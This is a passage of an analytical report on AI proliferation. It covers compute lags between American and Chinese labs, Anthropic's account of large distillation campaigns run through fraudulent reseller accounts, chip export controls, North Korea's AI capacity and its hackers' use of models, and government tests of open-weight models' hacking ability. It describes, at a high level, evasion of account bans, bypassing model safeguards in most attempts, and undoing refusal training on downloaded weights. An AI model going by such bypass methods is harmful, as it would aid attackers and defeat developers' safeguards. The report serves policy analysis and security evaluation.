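The contrast is even larger between some individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That is less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, released four months earlier, yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. Grok 4 was probably inefficient, however. GPT-5 scored about five points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and may have used around 16 times as much compute, though that estimate is speculative.

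*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways a developer with few chips could compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling the leaders' models.

A lab that is behind probably has no advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek has devised important techniques for this. But a lab must run large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale, and labs with more chips can run more of them. Those labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

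Copying is faster than inventing. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs built similar models within months, some with much less compute. But leaders also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their methods. A follower also needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader moves further ahead.

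Distillation is the one method that mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that it can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, and for a narrow skill such as school mathematics by far more. It works less well when the new model is much smaller than the one it learns from. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72%, a 32-billion-weight model distilled from it scored 62%, and a 1.5-billion-weight one scored 34%. Good reasoning across many tasks also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error, and a follower must still do this itself.

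A rough calculation indicates how these effects could combine. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a follower with G times less of it is behind by:

lag in years = log G / log g

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If nothing else improved, a tenfold gap in compute would put the follower 17 months behind. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and followers learn those methods at once, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same gap puts the follower only ten months behind. If distillation also lets the follower use a third of the compute it would otherwise need, the lag falls to about five months. Both factors of three are assumptions, but the result is close to the measured lag, so that lag can be explained without supposing that Chinese developers have secret chips or methods.

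### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it tried to extract |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
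| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, using tools, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The resellers spread the companies' questions across many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. Individual questions often looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent near-identical requests, tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

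DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a given answer, which produced worked examples for training. It also had Claude grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure traces. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, and its report does not include the underlying records. The detail about MiniMax is still persuasive, because Anthropic watched the campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model and could compare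 the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

The amounts differ enough to affect what each company could have done with them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil a model like DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long as MiniMax's, it got only around 1 billion tokens. That could help improve particular skills, but it can hardly account for DeepSeek's models as a whole.

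Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. It says that rapid Chinese progress, which observers have taken as evidence that the controls fail, depends in significant part on American models. That is a fair objection to judging the controls by Chinese test scores alone. Anthropic's claim that distilling at scale requires advanced chips is weaker. Training a model the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP and would cost about $20,000 at Grok 4's price per operation. Chip controls can't prevent training on that scale, though they can limit the reinforcement learning that often follows.

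These campaigns also complicate the claim that a capable state can rebuild what others have built, because a company that trains its model on Claude's answers has not shown that it could have reached the same level of ability alone. But Chinese companies train their own base models, run their own reinforcement learning and publish methods that American developers use. Without Claude's answers, they would probably still reach each level of ability, but later. For the strategists' argument, it is enough that China can follow, as long as the leading developers keep selling access to their models.

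When American developers withhold their best models, Chinese developers have to match them without training on their outputs. This tests how much Chinese progress depends on such training, known as distillation. If it depends heavily on distillation, China's lag should grow while those models stay private. If the lag stays at five to seven months, Chinese developers need the American models' outputs less than Anthropic suggests.

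### How much of the lag the controls cause

The seven-month lag is not a measure of how far controls have delayed China. American companies might well lead even without controls, because they have more money and attract many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones. Epoch's figures also begin in 2023, after the first controls, so we can't use them to compare the lag before and after.

The controls have kept some chips out of China. By January 2026 Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, roughly the computing power of one OpenAI-sized lab, according to the Institute for Progress. At $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the third quarter would amount to only about 80,000 chips. Beijing may be responsible for some of the shortfall. Toner noted in 2025 that the Chinese government had refused certain Nvidia chips, perhaps as a bargaining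 position.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the delay caused by the missing chips. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving a follower's compute sets it back by about three months, and cutting it to a quarter sets it back by about six. If Chinese developers would have had twice their present computing power without the controls, the controls would account for roughly half of the current lag. Nobody knows the true multiple, but smuggling and rented chips have kept it lower than regulators intended.

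So far the lag has shown no sign of growing by a year each year, as permanent denial would require. This supports the strategists' claim that controls only delay a capable state, but China has never faced controls without large gaps. The November 2026 rule closes one of the largest, and its effects on new models will take a year or more to appear. Epoch AI also sees reasons for the lag to grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each, and Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

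### What a delay of months is worth

The value of a delay depends on its purpose, and American officials have changed the purpose they give for the controls. Toner recalls that they first cited China's military and its human rights abuses. But drones use small chips, and facial recognition does not require a giant data centre. Officials then said the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI, which fits the controls much better. Later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning as a larger share of the chip market, which would make every chip sale to China a success.

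A few months can matter a good deal if the aim is to stay ahead in advanced AI. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lag means the leader's models can handle tasks more than three times as long. The lead could also grow as companies use their own models to speed up research. Epoch AI considers this effect modest so far but expects it to become important within a few years.

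Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. If China matched the best American model but had a tenth of the computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many AI programmers, researchers or hackers. This is a reason for controls even if China's models catch up. Exporting chips also reduces the computing power available in the United States, because chip factories have limited capacity. The Institute for Progress calculates that making an H200 for export uses capacity that could have gone to newer B200 chips with 1.7 times its processing performance.

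Advocates of controls also want time for defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. A JPMorganChase report assumes that China will develop comparable technology, so the delay helps only those who repair their systems before then.

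Opponents of strict controls believe that the United States gives up more than it gains from them. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that it was better to let Chinese companies rent chips outside China, because American suppliers earned the profits and the US government could monitor the companies and cut them off almost instantly in a crisis. Renting also gave Chinese companies slightly less reason to buy Chinese chips. Patel and colleagues still favour some restrictions, and prefer measures aimed at China's ability to make chips.

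This objection's strength depends on how much the controls have added to China's drive for self-sufficiency. Toner thinks that is an open question, because Beijing had concluded by 2015 at the latest that it could not rely on American suppliers. The loss of monitoring is easier to predict. SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese companies to train their models inside China and use foreign data centres mainly to run them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). American officials would then have fewer chips to cut off in a crisis and would learn less about what Chinese companies were training.

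## North Korea: a state with hackers and money but few AI chips

The strategists' claim about states applies only to those with talent and computing power, and few states have as much of either as China. North Korea has nuclear weapons, but UN sanctions forbid anyone to sell it electronics. Its hackers are among the world's most successful thieves, and in October 2026 they stole enough to pay for a dozen frontier training runs.

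### Research on old chips

North Korea has researched AI since at least 1998, when it developed a program called Eunbyul, according to *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) on 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) found that researchers have more recently concentrated on recognising patterns, speech and faces, and have not deployed cutting-edge models, according to Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research*.

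INSS also identified some of the hardware. According to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), it includes Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016; the GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018; and a Qualcomm phone processor. Nvidia rates the P100 at about a fiftieth of the speed of an H100. A thousand P100s would need nearly 20 years to do the computation used to train Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, which took a seventieth as much as Grok 4.

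The military may have better chips than these. *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (Daily NK, 2026) cites a source in China who said in January 2026 that agencies in charge of hacking teams and weapons research were ordering top-of-the-range chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Trading companies smuggle them across the Chinese border. The report relies on a single unnamed source who gave no quantities, so it is evidence that some modern chips get through but not that North Korea has thousands.

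In November 2026 North Korea presented its own chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University and a software company in Pyongyang developed it, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026). *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the on-screen warning to ask only about science and technology and to avoid "uncultured questions". The chatbot is weak evidence of training capacity, because a developer can build such a service by adapting a small open-weight model on a few gaming cards.

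### What the stolen money could buy

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Suspected North Korean hackers have stolen more than $13 billion since 2021.

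Set against the costs given earlier, the Binance theft looks like this:

| Purchase | Approximate price | What $6.3 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| A year of MiniMax's research compute | $141 million | 45 years' worth |
| Chip rental for Grok 4's final training run | $490 million | 13 runs |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | $5 billion | A little over one year's worth |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | A sixth of one |

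North Korea will receive much less than the full sum. Exchanges and investigators had frozen about $3 billion by early November, and the US Justice Department later got court permission to seize over $1.2 billion, according to *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (Reddy, 2026). Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze, so North Korea's income depends on the price they paid. If they paid a quarter of the face value, North Korea would still have about $1.6 billion, more than ten times MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute.

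North Korea also has uses for the money other than AI. American officials believe that the thefts pay for nuclear weapons and missiles, and ISW cites reporting that North Korea buys fuel and military equipment with cryptocurrency. Kim Jong Un also wants 12 large destroyers by the end of 2030. Even so, North Korea could afford to run an AI developer the size of MiniMax, but not one the size of OpenAI.

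### Why money alone does not become a data centre

Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $3 billion, and no company could legally sell them to North Korea. A company caught doing so would risk losing its access to Nvidia and to American banks. Smugglers move very large numbers of advanced chips into China, where they can hide them among billions of dollars' worth of ordinary servers. North Korea imports too little to hide a shipment of 100,000 chips, and it would be bidding against Chinese companies for them.

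Electricity is the next obstacle. In *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), the political scientist Khang Vu puts North Korea's electricity output in 2024 at 4.2% of South Korea's, and concludes that this is too little for the data centres it would need. South Korea generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year, so North Korea's average supply is a little under three gigawatts. Grok 4's training run drew about 126 megawatts on average, or 4% of North Korea's supply, which a poor dictatorship could divert if it wanted to. A one-gigawatt site like those leading developers now build would take a third of the country's supply.

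A large site would also be easy to find and attack. Vu points out that North Korea cannot scatter its data centres to protect them, because it generates so little electricity and its infrastructure outside the cities is poor. American and South Korean satellites watch the country closely and would almost certainly notice a building that used as much power as a town.

These obstacles rule out training a frontier model, but they hinder training a smaller one much less. A run the size of MAI-Base-1 would take about 1,600 H100s for three months. That is 200 servers, which would cost about $80 million at the prices Chinese buyers seem to pay for servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia. They would draw about two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary building or a tunnel. If failed experiments used as large a share of the computing as they do at MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole project would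 take those servers one to two years. North Korea would need to divert less than 1% of the AI chips that seem to be entering China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026.

North Korea might not need to import any chips, since it could rent them. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* describes a 38 North study that raised this possibility. North Korea could set up shell companies abroad and train its models in other countries' data centres, without smuggling chips or building a power station or data centre that satellites could photograph. The study did not accuse any cloud company of serving North Korea. A careful provider would ask who was renting 1,600 chips for months, but North Koreans have long experience of passing identity checks under false names.

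Skilled staff may therefore be the tightest limit, although Vu thinks North Korea has no shortage of them. It certainly has good programmers, but training a large model takes experience in keeping thousands of chips working together and spotting early when a run is going wrong. Engineers mostly get that experience on large clusters. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* says international exchange and internet access are problems, as well as hardware. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) explains that the UN has banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea since 2016.

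Despite having few AI chips, North Korea may be gaining AI expertise by placing its people in jobs at foreign companies. Thousands of its programmers work remotely for firms abroad under false identities, and some look specifically for jobs in AI, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). Investigators watched one North Korean interview with an AI company while he pasted the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him that day, all for AI development work. These jobs offer training as well as pay, and some of the workers have orders to steal their employers' technology. 38 North also cites reports of a new AI unit, Research Center 227, set up by North Korea's military intelligence service near the universities that train its hackers.

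### Using other people's models

So far North Korea has found it easier to use foreign models than to train its own. The clearest evidence comes from the South Korean security company Genians, which examined servers used by Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run language models on a user's own computers. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) explains that these programs appeal to the hackers because they can question a model and have it search their files without sending anything to an outside company.

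Genians found no evidence that Kimsuky had trained a model and judged that the group was still learning and testing existing tools, according to The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack to Boost Phishing and Automate Malware Development* (2026). Such tools mostly run small models on ordinary hardware, so Kimsuky was probably using a model much weaker than the best open-weight models. Smuggling in the server needed to run the largest open-weight models would be far easier than smuggling in a training cluster, and would be consistent with the few expensive chips in Daily NK's account.

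North Koreans also use AI models that run on their owners' servers. Besides getting help with interviews, they have used AI services to write phishing emails, debug malicious code and disguise their faces and voices. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that Google found a suspected North Korean group attacking cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe had exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware. Hackers who take over someone else's assistant don't need an account of their own.

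38 North describes North Korea as an opportunist that usually takes the easiest route instead of developing its own tools. Its hackers repurpose open-source code and buy stolen passwords, though they could write the code and steal the passwords themselves. If North Korea approaches AI the same way, its lack of a frontier model may partly be a sensible choice. A government that can download a capable model for free has little reason to spend two years and $80 million making one that might be worse.

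Sanctions have probably kept North Korea from training a frontier model, but they have done little to keep it from getting AI that helps with hacking. Its hackers were already dangerous before they used AI heavily, robbing exchanges of hundreds of millions of dollars. AI mostly lets them attack more targets with the same number of people.

### What a poor state has that a terrorist group lacks

If a terrorist group had $80 million and 200 servers, the police in most countries could search the building where it kept the servers, seize them and arrest the engineers. North Korea can keep servers on its own territory, where no other country can do this without risking a war with a nuclear power. Outside monitoring is also getting weaker. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked how North Korea evades sanctions. ISDP (2026), a brief from a Swedish think tank, argues that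 North Korea can use its mutual defence treaty with Russia to shield its weapons programmes and speed them up.

As a state, North Korea can lose money on a failed project without risking arrest, so it has time to develop skilled staff. It can pick promising children, send them to university and employ them for decades. It has trained hackers this way, and besides raising funds they could break into an AI developer and copy its weights, or run thousands of false accounts to distil a rented model. Terrorist groups have rarely been able to do anything similar. North Korea is far better equipped than they are to obtain a model, though it may be fair to call both "rogue actors" when judging their intentions.

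North Korea's allies have been of limited help in getting chips. It has sought Russia's help with AI, but The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) quotes a former South Korean diplomat who thinks Russia has little to offer, because it imports its own high-performance chips. China could do more. Relations have warmed since Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026, and much of North Korea's smuggled hardware already crosses the Chinese border. But China is short of advanced chips itself, and has no obvious reason to give thousands of them to an unpredictable neighbour. An ally could far more easily share a model, which is easy to copy, or let North Korean engineers use a data centre in the ally's territory.

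### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Russia shows that talent is not enough either. It has a strong tradition in mathematics and programming, a large economy and plenty of electricity, but it cannot make the chips that advanced AI requires. Sanctions imposed over the war in Ukraine force it to buy those chips through intermediaries. It can train modest models on the chips it gets, and its engineers can adapt foreign models well. For anything near the frontier, it depends on downloading models, as North Korea does, or on its spies to steal them.

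The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the opposite problem. It can pay for data centres and power them, but needs American permission to get the chips for them. In 2025 Helen Toner discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast a reported deal to supply the UAE with hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips. That is several times as many as xAI used for Grok 4, and each would be faster. OpenAI was involved in one of the planned data centres. With those chips, the UAE could train a frontier model if it hired enough skilled people, or it could host American models and rent them out.

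Companies that favour such deals argue that China would supply the UAE if the United States refused. Toner considers this unrealistic, because China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself. If she is right, the UAE has no other supplier, and the United States has real control over how fast the UAE's computing power grows. It has much less control over chips it has already delivered, which would keep working for years after a quarrel unless they could be disabled remotely or an American company ran the data centre.

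Permission can also change quickly for countries that have done nothing hostile. *South Korea's AI hub hopes rise* (Lee, 2026) notes that South Korea suddenly looked more attractive as a place for data centres when the United States extended its licence rules to five more countries in November 2026. South Korea may lack the electricity to take full advantage.

Among the UAE, Russia and North Korea, only the UAE has a realistic prospect of training a frontier model, and only while its supplier agrees. Russia and North Korea depend mainly on downloading models. North Korea also rents under false names, and its hackers make theft a serious possibility. What both countries can use depends more on whether developers publish their models' weights than on any chip control.

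## GLM and Kimi: Chinese open-weight models that anyone can download

The most capable models that anyone can download come mostly from two Chinese companies, Z.ai, which makes the GLM series, and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi series. A group that could never train such a model can still download a full copy, which is several hundred gigabytes in size.

### Tests of hacking ability

Governments have tested these models most thoroughly on hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight models with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes two kinds of test.

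The first had 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to ones suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. The open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

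In the second test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It began with access to the network and had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 typically got no further than around step 11. Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, reached the same point.

A larger gap on long attacks is expected, because small differences in reliability compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about half its attempts. At 95%, it would finish in about a fifth. But AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer test networks than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly over the long term.

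*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Each model receives the flawed program and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%.

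The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

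Open-weight models improved sharply a month later, in August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai made it entirely by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to build attacks had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular ran 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that no openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

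Z.ai's 54% is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two may have run the test differently. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to selected partners because of how it could be misused. About four months later, a model that anyone can download came close to it in this one skill.

### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by four months, averaged over releases since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in hacking for GLM-5.3.

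| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
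| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best available | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that hacking is harder to copy than general ability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. If Barry's count starts from GLM-5.3's release in August, it puts that model level with closed models from January or February. AISI and CAISI had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2 at that level. A single estimate could easily be off by two months.

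Epoch AI calculated its four-month average in May, a month after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. After a jump like that, followers can improve quickly and still fall further behind for a while.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap has moved in cycles. A leading company makes an advance, such as training models to reason at length, and the others work out how it was done. Open-weight models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, but only about five to match Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. It concludes that open models catch up in half the time with each generation. That trend rests on three generations, and developers can train models specifically to do well on public tests. Kimi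 K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

### What a downloader still needs

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, they take up 753 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so running the model takes a server with eight of them. The chips would cost about $240,000 to buy at $30,000 each, or $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour.

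Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night, and that it can carry out attacks with hardly any human help. The first claim is plausible, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. The second goes beyond what the published tests above showed, and those tests used the larger model.

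A user with no hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. The company can read his requests and refuse to serve him, but it may not, and if it does, he can go to one of the many others that host the same model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used such companies to run GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. They presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies, including Z.ai, stopped them.

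The attacks also show that a user still needs considerable skill. GLM-5.3 worked for up to 48 hours without human help on each $1,000 attack. Before that, Ament and colleagues had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests, which brought their total spending on Firefox to more than $100,000. They spent about the same amount on Chrome and failed. A criminal group would need engineers who could do this preparation, but it would pay for it only once and could then attack each new version cheaply.

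An attacker whose method works in a laboratory still has to bring real victims to his web page and turn their stolen passwords into money without getting caught. Professional criminals already know how to do both, so a downloaded model helps them more than it helps beginners. Real companies are also harder targets than AISI's simulated network, which had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

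A biological attack requires far more than advice, including a laboratory, materials and practical skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not measure whether the answers were correct. The evidence that open-weight models help attackers is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biological attacks.

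### Why safeguards on downloaded weights are weak

The filters and account checks on a hosted model do not apply to a private copy. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a user with the weights can undo.

Often the user does not even need to do that. CAISI gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when CAISI added well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack but had no stated purpose. This probably explains why the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on hacking or biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

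GLM-5.3 was no better protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed on Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with CAISI's and with the experience of Ament and colleagues.

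Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of closed models can repair the safeguards for every user at once, but Z.ai cannot change a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's server.

### How developers have held back

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, planning to let selected security partners evaluate the model for about two weeks first. It was less cautious with GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, so two weeks gives their developers about two chances to fix what the partners find, but companies that update their systems once a quarter gain almost nothing from the delay.

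Z.ai also seems not to have planned for the ability that made the delay necessary. It trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's ability to exploit those flaws grew more than the company intended. When a developer learns of a dangerous skill only after training, it has already paid for the model by the time it decides what to do with it.

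Moonshot tried to limit the skill itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

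A model that is good at writing and analysing software will be fairly good at attacking it, so removing material about attacks from the training data has limited effect. The method may work better for pathogens, because most customers have no use for the dangerous knowledge. Its advantage over training a model to refuse is that a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find it and train the model on it, though small teams can do this kind of post-training.

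### Why one release is enough

GLM-5.3 is available in every country, including those whose governments would have forbidden its release. An American law against publishing such models would not have applied to Z.ai. The US government could order American websites to remove the weights, but users could still download them from foreign sites or copy them from each other.

This is a problem for the strategists' argument. If several states can rebuild a dangerous ability and one of them lets its companies publish it, terrorists everywhere can download it. Keeping the ability from non-state actors for long therefore depends on agreement among the states that, according to the strategists, nobody can stop from acquiring it.

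Even a small willingness to publish has a large effect when there are many developers. Suppose that *n* developers have a dangerous ability and each has a probability *p* of publishing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If each of seven developers had a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that none of them would publish is 48% over one year and 11% over three. The 10% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, although in practice they watch one another. Still, it shows why voluntary caution by most of them isn't enough. A rule that applied to all seven would make their decisions depend on one government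 rather than on each company's board.

Neither the United States nor China has such a rule. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, and American companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In China, Xi Jinping has backed open weights. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says Chinese regulation focuses more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

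### The case for open release

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before banning open weights. AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also points out that a hospital or bank can run one without sending its data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to their own work, and no company can withdraw it or change it without notice. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

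Open-weight models also help defenders. Z.ai launched a service alongside GLM-5.3 that searches software for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews, predicts that companies will benefit from a cheaper way to check their systems. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but only Anthropic's chosen partners could use it. A small software project outside that group may have to rely on an open-weight model.

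Clem Delangue, whose staff at Hugging Face investigated an attack with GLM-5.2, goes further and argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, depending on the defender. A browser maker can find a flaw and send out a fix within days, while a hospital may know about a flaw for months before it can safely replace the affected equipment. The Firefox attacks also show that attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

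In July, Kimi K3 failed to take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the danger may be exaggerated. That was a fair reading of the July test, but GLM-5.3's overall score on the same benchmark was much higher a month later.

The most practical objection to a national ban is that it would give up these benefits without denying terrorists anything, because foreign developers would keep publishing models. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a much weaker one against a joint restriction by the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the best models.

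### What the United States and China have agreed

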